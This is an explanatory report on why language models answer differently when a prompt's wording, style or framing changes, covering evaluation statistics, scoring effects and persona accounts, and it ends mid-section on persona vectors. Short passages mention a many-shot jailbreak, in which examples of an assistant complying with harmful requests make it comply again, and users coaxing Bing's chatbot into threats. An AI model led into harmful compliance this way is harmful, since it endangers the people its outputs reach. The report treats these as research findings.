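# Context dependence in language model behavior: signal or measurement noise?

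## What changes when a prompt changes

Context dependence is a language model's tendency to give different answers when the text around a question changes. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The model's context is everything it has received before it produces its next output, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and the question itself. Rewording a question, moving it into a news article, or swapping polite prose for slang changes the context and can change the answer.

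Researchers disagree about how to interpret the variation in a model's behavior when its prompt changes. Some treat it as error around a stable quantity, such as the model's honesty or its politics, and average it away. Others hold that responding to context is what the model computes, so averaging discards the behavior worth studying. Which view is right affects which number people who test models should report and which behavior people who study model internals should explain.

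### From context to probabilities

Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, describe how behavioral research treats a model: as a function that takes in text and returns a probability distribution over output text. If x stands for the context and y for a possible reply, the model supplies p(y | x), the probability of y given x. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For a reply of n tokens,

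p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so that each token, once chosen, joins the context for the next. To get an actual reply, software has to pick tokens from these distributions. It can always take the most probable one (greedy sampling), or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often the less likely tokens come up.

A language model always responds to some context, so an evaluator who asks a bare question has still chosen one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.2 million choices that five models made between pairs of countries or outcomes. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no setting at all. Without a setting, their reasoning was formal and heavily hedged, and all five ranked the countries of the Global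 North higher than they did on average across the settings.

Developers shape p(y | x) in two phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. This produces a base model. To predict such different documents well, the model has to infer what kind of document it has been given, because the same sentence continues differently in a court filing than in a group chat.

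Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and continues with training toward answers that people or other models rate higher. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 model family, describes pretraining and two further stages of base training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

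Post-training can also change how strongly a piece of context affects the answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied how common the prompt said AI texts were. An ideal judge would shift its odds by as much as the stated odds changed. The base models shifted theirs too little, and most of the post-trained models shifted theirs too much.

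### An invented example

The running example in this report is invented, including its numbers. A researcher asks a model, in four different wordings, whether to report a coworker who padded an expense claim. Two wordings are formal, such as "An employee has learned that a colleague submitted an inflated expense claim. Should the employee report it?" The other two are casual, such as "so a guy at work padded his expense claim. report him or nah?" The researcher collects 100 replies to each wording. The model recommends reporting in 82% and 78% of replies to the formal wordings, and in 34% and 26% of replies to the casual ones.

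*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses wrongdoing. The prompts came from a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots to fill, and varied how serious the offence was, how close the witness was to the offender, and whether the question was "Is it right to report it", "Do people report it" or "Do you report it". The share of "yes" answers rose with the severity of the offence and fell as the offender moved from stranger to family member. Every model had a median reporting rate above 90% when asked what is right, but the rates were much lower and more scattered when the models were asked what people do.

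In that design, each reporting rate pools 27 prompts, among them "close friend", "best friend" and "longtime friend". The study treats these as interchangeable, but it treats the difference between a friend and a stranger as a finding. So it averages over some changes of wording and draws conclusions from others. Nearly every study of prompts does this somewhere, and it is hard to justify which changes belong in which group.

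### Three sources of variation

A model may answer the same question differently the second time because the software drew different tokens from the same distribution. The effect of this sampling variation on an average shrinks predictably as the number of replies grows. With 100 replies per wording, the 4-point gap between the two formal wordings has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and the 8-point gap between the two casual ones has a standard error of about 6.5, so sampling variation could easily have produced either gap. The 50-point gap between the formal and casual averages is more than ten standard errors, which is too large for sampling variation to explain.

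A wording variant is a version of the prompt that the researcher intends to mean the same as the original. Prompt sensitivity is the change in answers or scores across such variants. A framing is a feature of the context, such as its setting, audience or purpose, that could give a reader reason to answer differently.

These definitions can overlap, because one depends on what the researcher intends and the other on what a reader could reasonably infer. The researcher may have meant the casual versions of the expense question only as rewordings, but a reader could take slang as a sign that the asker wants a friend's opinion and not a compliance officer's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) likewise observe in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that a colloquial first-person account of a moral dilemma and a formal third-person one may contain the same moral facts but resemble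 very different parts of the training data. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if a paraphrase invites a different reading, a different answer is not evidence of failure.

Several recent studies measured more than one of these sources. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They made small edits to irrelevant details and, separately, retold each story from another point of view. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked for advice on risky decisions and stated the odds as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, retold dilemmas to bring out particular values and compared the effect with that of plain paraphrase. Trhlik and colleagues ran paraphrase and temperature checks alongside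 their writing tasks.

| Study | What the percentages count | Same wording again | Reworded | Reframed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Changed verdicts on who is to blame, four models | 4–13% | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Changed recommendations, three models | 7.1% | – | 34.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Changed choices, Llama-3.1-8B, value-laden retelling | – | 18.0% | 39.9% |
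| Trhlik and colleagues | Tests that detect a shift in country rankings, Llama-3.3-70B | 5% (temperature changed) | 10% | 37% |

The rows are not comparable with one another. The last row counts statistical tests rather than changed answers, and roughly 5% of such tests come out significant by chance when nothing has changed. Within each row, reframing changes the answers more than rewording or repetition does. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their stiff templates as conversational requests, framing still changed 34.2% of recommendations, compared with 36.8% before. But few of the changes they recorded were reversals. In their larger test of seven models, only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no", and nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain".

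Framing doesn't always change a model's choices more than paraphrase does, and paraphrase can itself have an effect. Hwang and colleagues also tried making one option's description more vivid, but this changed no more choices than paraphrase alone in any of the three models in their main comparison. Paraphrase itself changed 18% of Llama's choices in the value-laden comparison, which is a lot for a change that should have no effect.

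None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the effect sizes may have changed. There is little evidence that the effect disappears in more capable models. Among the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested on countries, the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to setting, with 15 detectable shifts in 60 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33.

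### One number or a pattern

In the invented example, the model recommends reporting in 55% of replies, averaged over the four prompts. On one interpretation, 55% estimates the model's disposition to report, and each prompt's deviation from that average is error, as if the prompts gave four imperfect measurements of one quantity. Liu and Chu take a similar view in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), where they describe prompt sensitivity as making the output unreliable by amplifying its variance. They also found that in existing models the prompt template influences the raw output scores more than the question does, which is alarming if the template is only a way of presenting the question.

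On the other reading, the prompt's style has a real effect on the model's behavior. No prompt in the example yields a rate close to 55%, so nobody who writes to the model in either style will see that behavior. The 55% average also depends on the researcher choosing two formal wordings and two casual ones; three formal and one casual would have put it near 68%. On this view, the drop from 80% to 30% is what needs explaining. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives one reason for this view: a prompt influences which task the model infers it has been set. Persona accounts, such as that of Marks and colleagues, go further and suppose that context affects which character the model writes as.

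Researchers who study the values of models still disagree about this. Trhlik and colleagues respond to earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted a single scale of utilities to each model's choices and treated the remaining inconsistency as random. Trhlik and colleagues found that the order of all 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Within narrower groups of outcomes, the order often changed, and so did the exchange rates between outcomes. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the smallest. A model's coarse ordering can therefore be stable while its finer judgments are not, and whether one number or a pattern better describes its behavior may depend on the question it is given.

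Collecting more replies will not settle the disagreement about the expense claim, because both sides accept the four percentages but disagree about what they measure.

### Evaluations, circuits and activation patching

An evaluation is a test for an AI system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* breaks it into tasks, each with inputs and a criterion of success; trials, which are repeated attempts at a task; and graders, which score the result. The construct is the property the test is meant to measure, such as honesty or arithmetic skill. The readout is the procedure that turns output into a score. It may match answers against a key, compare token probabilities, or have a second model judge the reply. The expense example has four prompts with 100 trials each, and its readout sorts replies into "report" and everything else. The construct is less clear, and might be integrity, deference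 to employers, or just a tendency to recommend formal procedures.

The test setup is also part of the context. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemmas the same but asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Both effects are about as large as their point-of-view effect, though many evaluators would regard these choices as formatting.

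An evaluation records a model's output. To find out how the model produced it, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token position in each layer. Most of the computation happens in attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that reproduces a chosen behavior, and its faithfulness is how closely it does so when it runs alone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a small example with two attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the text now reads "Mr D", one head has marked which token followed "D" the first time, and the other uses that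 mark to raise the probability of the same token coming next.

Activation patching tests whether a component causally contributes to a behavior. Rai and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the France prompt with one component's output replaced by its value from the Italy run. If the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" drops sharply, the original answer depended on that component. Putting the component's France activation into the Italy run instead measures how much it can restore the preference for "Paris". The first test shows whether the behavior needs the component, and the second shows whether the component is enough to restore the behavior at least partly, so the two tests may identify different components.

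In the expense example, a researcher could store the activations from a formal wording and insert them, one component at a time, into the run on a casual wording. The texts differ in length, so the natural place to patch is a position that both share, such as the last one before the answer. If the preference for "report" rises toward its level under the formal wording, the patched component carries some of the effect of formality. If the researcher instead compares the padded claim with an honest one and words both formally, patching will reveal the components that respond to the padding but not those that respond to formality, because formality is the same in both runs.

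## Treating variation across prompts as measurement error

Educational testers have long had to deal with scores that change when the student has not. A student may write a better essay on Tuesday than on Monday, or do better on one topic than on another. Classical test theory describes this with one equation,

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average a student would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error is the gap between that average and the score on a particular occasion. If the errors are independent, averaging n scores divides the error variance by n.

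In the expense example, X is the reporting rate under one wording, and T is the average rate over all the wordings the researcher might have used. The best estimate of T is 55%, which makes the errors +27 and +23 points for the formal wordings and −21 and −29 points for the casual ones. The equation would fit any set of rates, because every set has an average and deviations from it, so the fit is not evidence that the model has a stable disposition to report.

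### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory puts every cause of variation into the single term E. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits that term up. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that a tester picks one of many possible test forms, occasions and examiners, and that each choice can add its own error. They call each of these dimensions a facet. The theory replaces the true score with a universe score, which is the average over every observation the tester would have accepted as equally useful. Two testers who accept different sets of observations therefore estimate different universe scores for the same student.

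For a language model, the facets might be questions (Q), wordings (W) and repetitions. The score on question i, in wording v, on repetition r is then

Y = μ + Qᵢ + Wᵥ + QWᵢᵥ + eᵢᵥᵣ

Here μ is the overall mean, Qᵢ is how much easier or harder the question is than average, and Wᵥ is how much the wording raises or lowers scores on all questions. The interaction QWᵢᵥ is the extra effect of that wording on that question, and e is what still varies between repetitions. With N questions, V wordings and R repetitions of each combination, the error variance of the mean score is

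σ²(Q)/N + σ²(W)/V + σ²(QW)/(NV) + σ²(e)/(NVR)

Repetitions shrink only the last term. The wording term does not depend on N, so an evaluator who asks a model ten thousand questions in a single wording still has all the error from that wording.

The same arithmetic applies when another model judges the replies. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgments and estimated the reliability of several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Reliability is the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested. With one judge scoring MT-Bench, adding questions could not raise reliability above 0.60, and adding a second judge helped more than any number of extra questions. Leaving out the weak and outdated judges raised the one-judge limit to 0.80.

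### The exchangeability assumption

These formulas treat the wordings as random draws from a universe of acceptable ones. The wordings are then exchangeable, which means that before collecting any replies, the researcher has no reason to expect one wording to score higher than another, or one pair to score more alike than another pair, though the scores may turn out to differ. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam noted in 1965 that random sampling is a much weaker assumption than the older requirement that all conditions have equal variances and equal correlations. It is still a strong assumption for the expense prompts, because anyone who knew that two of the four were in slang could have guessed that those two would score alike.

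In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) explicitly lists exchangeability among the formal assumptions. Messing also requires all prompt variants to measure the same construct, which means they must share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The four expense prompts arguably meet these requirements, since none of them concerns tone or audience.

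*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different criterion, accepting a change to a prompt if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. This works for a benchmark with an answer key, but the expense question has none. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) treats the effects of prompt formatting as noise by definition. It defines "prediction noise" as the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question, and includes prompt formatting alongside random seeds among the possible sources. Whether particular variants are equivalent is a separate question from what follows if they are.

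### The expense claim under two assumptions

The rates for the four expense prompts have a standard deviation of 29.1 points. If the prompts are exchangeable, dividing by the square root of 4 gives the 55% average a standard error of about 14.5 points. With only four prompts, a 95% interval runs from about 9% to just over 100%, so the researcher knows almost nothing about the universe score despite having 400 replies. Treating those replies as independent draws from one pool would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small for generalizing to other wordings.

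Collecting ten times as many replies to the same four prompts would lower the standard error only from 14.5 to 14.4 points. Spreading the original 400 replies over sixteen wordings, with 25 replies to each, would lower it to about 7.5 if the new wordings varied as much as the old ones.

Now suppose the researcher treats style as a condition of interest and only the wordings within each style as exchangeable. The variance is 8 squared points between the two formal rates and 32 between the two casual rates, an average of 20. Sampling variation alone would produce about 18.

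| | Four exchangeable prompts | Style held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 55% | 80% formal, 30% casual |
| Variance between wordings, in squared points | 847 | 20 |
| Variance that sampling alone predicts | 18 | 18 |
| Standard error of the 55% average | 14.5 points | 2.2 points |

Once the researcher separates the styles, almost no variation is left to attribute to wording. In the formal pair, the observed variance is smaller than expected from sampling alone, so the estimated variance due to wording is negative. Shavelson and Webb explain that negative estimates can come from sampling error or a wrong model, and report that Cronbach's group suggested replacing them with zero. But four prompts are too few to show that rewording has no effect. If rewording within a style changed the rate with a standard deviation of 10 points, gaps as small as these would still occur about one time in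 six.

The same replies give the 55% average a standard error of 14.5 points in the left column and 2.2 in the right. The left figure is larger because it allows for all the styles that could have come up but did not, while the right figure applies only to an equal mix of these two styles.

### Context as a condition of interest

The formulas do not determine which column to use. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) stresses that the investigator decides which prompts and raters belong to the universe, and that other investigators may reasonably choose differently. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for many others, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang) notes that the theory accommodates both, although practical guidance on fixed facets has been scarce.

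Brennan gives the example of a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters. Some students do better on one prompt than on another, and this interaction between student and prompt has a variance of 0.05 in the averaged scores. If the prompts are a random sample, the 0.05 counts as error, and the test's reliability is 0.74. If the tester cares only about those three prompts, Brennan's rules count the 0.05 as universe-score variance instead, and the reliability calculated from the same ratings rises to 0.88.

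Some recent studies of language models treat differences between prompts as part of what they measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* combines 14 models with three prompt configurations and treats the 42 combinations as 42 systems, so judges should detect differences between configurations of the same model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, puts prompt variance in the numerator of its reliability coefficient, so an audit is more reliable when prompts differ more relative to the noise. Even Messing, who treats wordings as random, holds temperature fixed and compares it to a dose. A researcher can therefore accept all of generalizability theory and still regard the effect of formality on the expense answers as a finding.

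### Formatting effects and the readout

Much of the early concern about prompt sensitivity came from the effects of formatting. Messing cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues, who found that formatting choices alone could shift a model's accuracy by 76 points. The title of their paper calls such features "spurious", which assumes that they should not affect the answer. That assumption is hard to dispute for a separator or an extra space. A spread of 76 points would make most published comparisons between models meaningless.

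A year later, in *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this sensitivity came from the way answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy sampling. They scored the results both with conventional methods, which use option probabilities or fixed extraction rules, and with a judge model that decided whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

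On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional readout, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional readout did as well as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96, because its rules were careful enough to recognize equivalent expressions.

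The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Hua and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 with the judge, but that figure covers all seven models. For the four open models, the only ones the conventional readout could score, the correlation rose from 0.15 to just 0.50 with the judge. Adding the three proprietary models probably made the order easier to reproduce because they differ more from the others in ability.

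Average accuracy can also stay level across templates while individual answers change, because a template that makes the model miss some questions helps it answer others correctly. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the reply was correct. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

Messing ran into the readout problem while measuring MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. One of five prompt variants left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it ran too long and got cut off. Messing excluded that variant. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

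These results justify suspicion of any large prompt effect measured by matching letters or comparing token probabilities. They apply less to the expense claim, because if the replies to the casual prompts really do advise staying out of it, a better readout will show the same 50-point gap.

### How much of the variance comes from prompts

Several studies from 2026 report how much of the variance in scores is attributable to prompts. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, stray punctuation, added phrases and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the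 teachers' pupils learned.

| Study | Design | What varies | Share due to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | 8 models, standard benchmarks, one run per prompt | Whether a single answer is correct | About half in most open-weight models; over 25% in commercial ones |
| Messing | 3 models, 200 MMLU questions, 4 wordings | Mean accuracy | 2.7% |
| Messing | 141 replies to safety prompts, 3 judges, 5 wordings of the judge's instructions | Mean safety rating | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% from wordings that affect judges differently |
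| Haase and colleagues | 12 models, 10 prompts, 100 replies to each | Originality of ideas | 36.4% |
| Haase and colleagues | The same replies | Number of ideas | 4.2% |
| Hardy and Kim | 16 models, several prompting strategies | Error in predicting pupils' learning | 15%, model and prompt together |

"About half" and 2.7% differ mostly because the two studies divide up different quantities. If a rewording makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, both changes add to the share that Romanou and colleagues report, but they cancel in Messing's mean. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of their prompt variance may be sampling variation, and they describe their figure as an upper bound. Messing's four MMLU wordings kept the answer format constant and produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

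The effect also depends on the kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo or altered spacing, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six benchmarks, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. For GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, so the effects of paraphrasing are often small, but not always.

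The creativity experiment is the closest real counterpart to the expense claim. Its ten prompts include a plain request, five deliberate strategies (one tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet) and four minor changes, such as synonyms, reordered information and spelling errors. The minor changes produced about as much originality as the plain request, while three of the strategies, including the creative persona, produced more. Most of the 36.4% therefore comes from prompts that give the model a reason to answer differently, and a pool of only minor changes would probably have yielded a much smaller share. A single "prompt variance" for all ten hides this difference, just as 14.5 points hides the split between formal and casual.

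### What averaging achieves

The case for averaging across prompts is strongest when an evaluator wants to compare models and doesn't care about the wording. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A ranking based on one wording partly reflects how well each model handles that wording.

Averaging also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. An evaluator who compares two mid-scoring models using one answer per problem, and ignores that both models faced the same problems, needs a gap of about 11 points to reach conventional statistical significance. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. More repetitions cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 164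 problems. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions.

Error bars that ignore prompt wording can become less reliable as the data grow. Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two chatbots, using three judge models and five wordings of the judge's instructions. With 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around a single configuration's result. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and wordings contained the target at least 95% of the time.

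That test somewhat favors averaging, because Messing defined the target as the mean over those same judges and wordings. Agreement with individual human votes is better evidence, since the votes are independent of the pipeline. Averaging over judges and wordings raised that agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored replies on a five-point scale.

Averaging cannot correct an error that every measurement shares. In the classroom study, the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and combining several models made the ratings a worse guide to what pupils had learned. Averaging across wordings is appropriate when they come from the range the evaluator wants to generalize to and the differences between them don't matter in themselves. A test of arithmetic skill that varies typos and option labels nearly meets both conditions.

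### What the average describes

The expense claim meets neither condition well. If the researcher added hundreds of wordings, half formal and half casual, and they behaved like the first four, the standard error would shrink toward zero, but the average would still describe neither style. Few people have reason to want that average, however precise it is. An average weighted by how often people use each style would at least describe what a population of users receives, though not what any one user receives.

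Random-effects models can make such an average look more typical than it is. Hardy and Kim, for instance, assume that prompt effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, which would place most prompts near the overall mean. Four prompts are too few to show the shape of a distribution, but a bell curve would not lead us to expect two tight clusters 50 points apart.

A benchmark accuracy of 80% may mean that a model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, or that it answers each of the 100 correctly in 80% of wordings. Someone relying on the model for one particular question would want to know which. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting reliable capability and latent capability alongside the expected accuracy across paraphrases.

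Rankings of models can mislead in the same way. Grok 4.1 ranked third for average originality across all ten creativity prompts, but it ranked first when the prompt gave it the creative persona and as low as eleventh on other prompts. Its average understates how well it would serve a user who wants a model to write in character, and may greatly overstate how well it would serve a user who types a plain request.

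## Treating context-dependent behavior as the model's own computation

In simulator and persona accounts, Grok 4.1's rise from eleventh place to first is behavior to explain, whereas averaging across the ten creativity prompts treats it as scatter. On the simulator account, a model infers from its context what kind of source would produce the text, and continues as that source would. A persona is one such source, a character with traits and dispositions that the model represents and can write as. A prompt that calls the model the most creative person on the planet describes a different source from a plain request, so on this account the model should produce different ideas in response to each.

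If the account is right, the 50-point gap in the expense example comes from the model doing what pretraining taught it. The casual wordings resemble a message between friends, who often advise staying out of it, and the formal ones resemble a question to an HR department.

### From simulators to the Assistant

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the simulator account in a 2022 essay about models trained only to predict text. Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters it produces to things that obey those laws. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so neither result measures the laws themselves. Likewise, a wrong answer under one prompt is evidence about one simulated character, and another prompt may produce a character who knows the answer.

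In the same year, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a related idea on a miniature encyclopedia with three kinds of authors in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single author, and trained a small recurrent network (an older kind of language model) to predict them without author labels.

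Of the articles that the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had inferred something about the author that affected what it wrote next.

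Because the encyclopedia contradicts itself, there is no good answer to what this network believes, but we can say what it will write after five A-type propositions. Andreas argues that the same holds for a real model trained on text from people who disagree, so we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about a given proposition. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single belief score from a base model. However, real models infer authors less cleanly than the toy network did. In one of Andreas's samples, from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and also that their mother always made it for them.

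*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies janus's idea to chatbots. It compares a chatbot to an improvising performer who starts with a sketch of a part and fills it in as the scene goes on. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the model plays the one who has supposedly thought of an object. If the human gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits its earlier answers. If the human regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which a player who had picked an object at the start could not do.

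These accounts differ in what they claim about what happens inside the network. Andreas holds that models sometimes represent an author's beliefs and goals internally and that these representations influence the output. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters explicitly, and offer role play mainly as a vocabulary for describing behavior.

They also differ over how far post-training settles the model on one character. Janus writes mostly about base models, as do Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that a base model has any true voice of its own. They note that companies use prompts and fine-tuning to make chatbots friendly and polite, but that in early 2023 users could still coax Microsoft's Bing chatbot into threats and declarations of love.

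Marks, Lindsey and Olah give post-training a larger role. In their persona selection model, a base model has many hypotheses about the Assistant, the character who answers in a chat, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and less to the others. The result is still a distribution over hypotheses, so the context continues to affect which version of the Assistant a user meets. This is how they explain why filling a prompt with examples of the Assistant answering harmful requests can make the model answer another one. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, so their model does not support treating 55% as the Assistant's true rate of recommending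 a report.

Post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that ends just before the result of a coin flip, which decides between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Text prediction alone would not explain Sonnet's skew toward "heads", because a coin is no more likely to land on the side the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

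### A weighted mixture of characters

All of these accounts fit one formula. If c stands for a character, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | c, x)

where the sum runs over all the characters the model might write as. The weight p(c | x) is the probability of character c given the context, and p(y | c, x) is the probability that this character would give reply y.

Suppose the expense question calls up two characters. An adviser says "report" 90% of the time and a friend says it 10% of the time. If the adviser has weight w, the model recommends reporting at a rate of

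0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

The formal wordings average 80%, which requires w = 0.875. The casual wordings average 30%, which requires w = 0.25. The adviser's odds are therefore 7 to 1 in formal contexts and 1 to 3 in casual ones, so changing the style from casual to formal multiplies them by 21.

Under the mixture, sampling variation also has two sources. Of every 100 replies to a formal wording, 20 do not recommend reporting. About 11 of those come from the friend, who still has a weight of 0.125, and about 9 are atypical replies from the adviser. An evaluator who averages over repetitions treats all 20 as the same kind of randomness.

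The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds whatever c stands for. It becomes a theory only when someone restricts it, for example by allowing just a few characters and requiring each to answer much the same way in any style. Without such restrictions, the two observed rates barely constrain the characters. Any pair will fit if one says "report" at least 80% of the time and the other at most 30%. For example, if a zealot always says "report" and a loyalist never does, weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on the zealot would reproduce the two rates.

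A single, unchanging character could also explain all the numbers, if it were an adviser who recommends reporting 80% of the time when advising strangers and 30% of the time when advising friends. People often speak differently to friends and strangers, and personality researchers have had to decide whether to call this one disposition or several.

### Predicting the answer to a second question

The mixture earns some credibility if it can predict answers that played no part in fitting it. The researcher might ask a second question in both styles, such as whether it would be better to speak to the colleague first. Suppose the adviser would say yes 20% of the time and the friend 60%. The weights from the first question then predict

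- formal: 0.875 × 20% + 0.125 × 60% = 25%
- casual: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%

The researcher has to measure the 20% and 60% separately, perhaps by instructing the model to answer as a compliance adviser or as a close friend. If the researcher chooses these values after seeing the answers, they can fit almost anything. Measuring the 90% and 10% in the same way would be better, because the researcher would then have only the weights to estimate.

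If the model's answer rates are 25% and 50%, the prediction is correct, but other pairs of characters could also produce those rates. The zealot and the loyalist would do so if they said yes to the second question 15% and 65% of the time. Asking both questions in one conversation helps to distinguish the pairs, because the first reply is then evidence about which character is speaking. In a formal conversation, a recommendation to report raises the adviser's weight from 0.875 to 0.98, and any other reply lowers it to 0.44.

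| How often each character says "report" | Weight on the first character, formal and casual | How often each says yes to the second question | Yes in a formal conversation, after "report" and after any other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.875 and 0.25 | 20% and 60% | 20.6% and 42.5% |
| 100% and 0% | 0.80 and 0.30 | 15% and 65% | 15% and 65% |
| 85% and 25% | 0.917 and 0.083 | 22.5% and 52.5% | 23.3% and 31.9% |

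All three rows predict 25% and 50% when the second question is asked in a fresh conversation, but their predictions differ in the last column. That column assumes that each character answers the two questions independently, which is doubtful because a model may stay consistent with its previous reply for reasons unrelated to character. But a general tendency to stay consistent could produce a gap of any size, while each pair of characters predicts a specific gap.

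### Traits as directions in a model's activations

If characters are part of the computation, researchers should be able to find them in a model's activations without relying only on its answers. Chen and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, called persona vectors, which starts with pairs of system prompts. In the pairs that *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints for the trait "evil", one prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant and should show malice, and the other tells it to be helpful and care about human wellbeing. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. The researcher then averages the activations in each condition and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that should point toward the trait.

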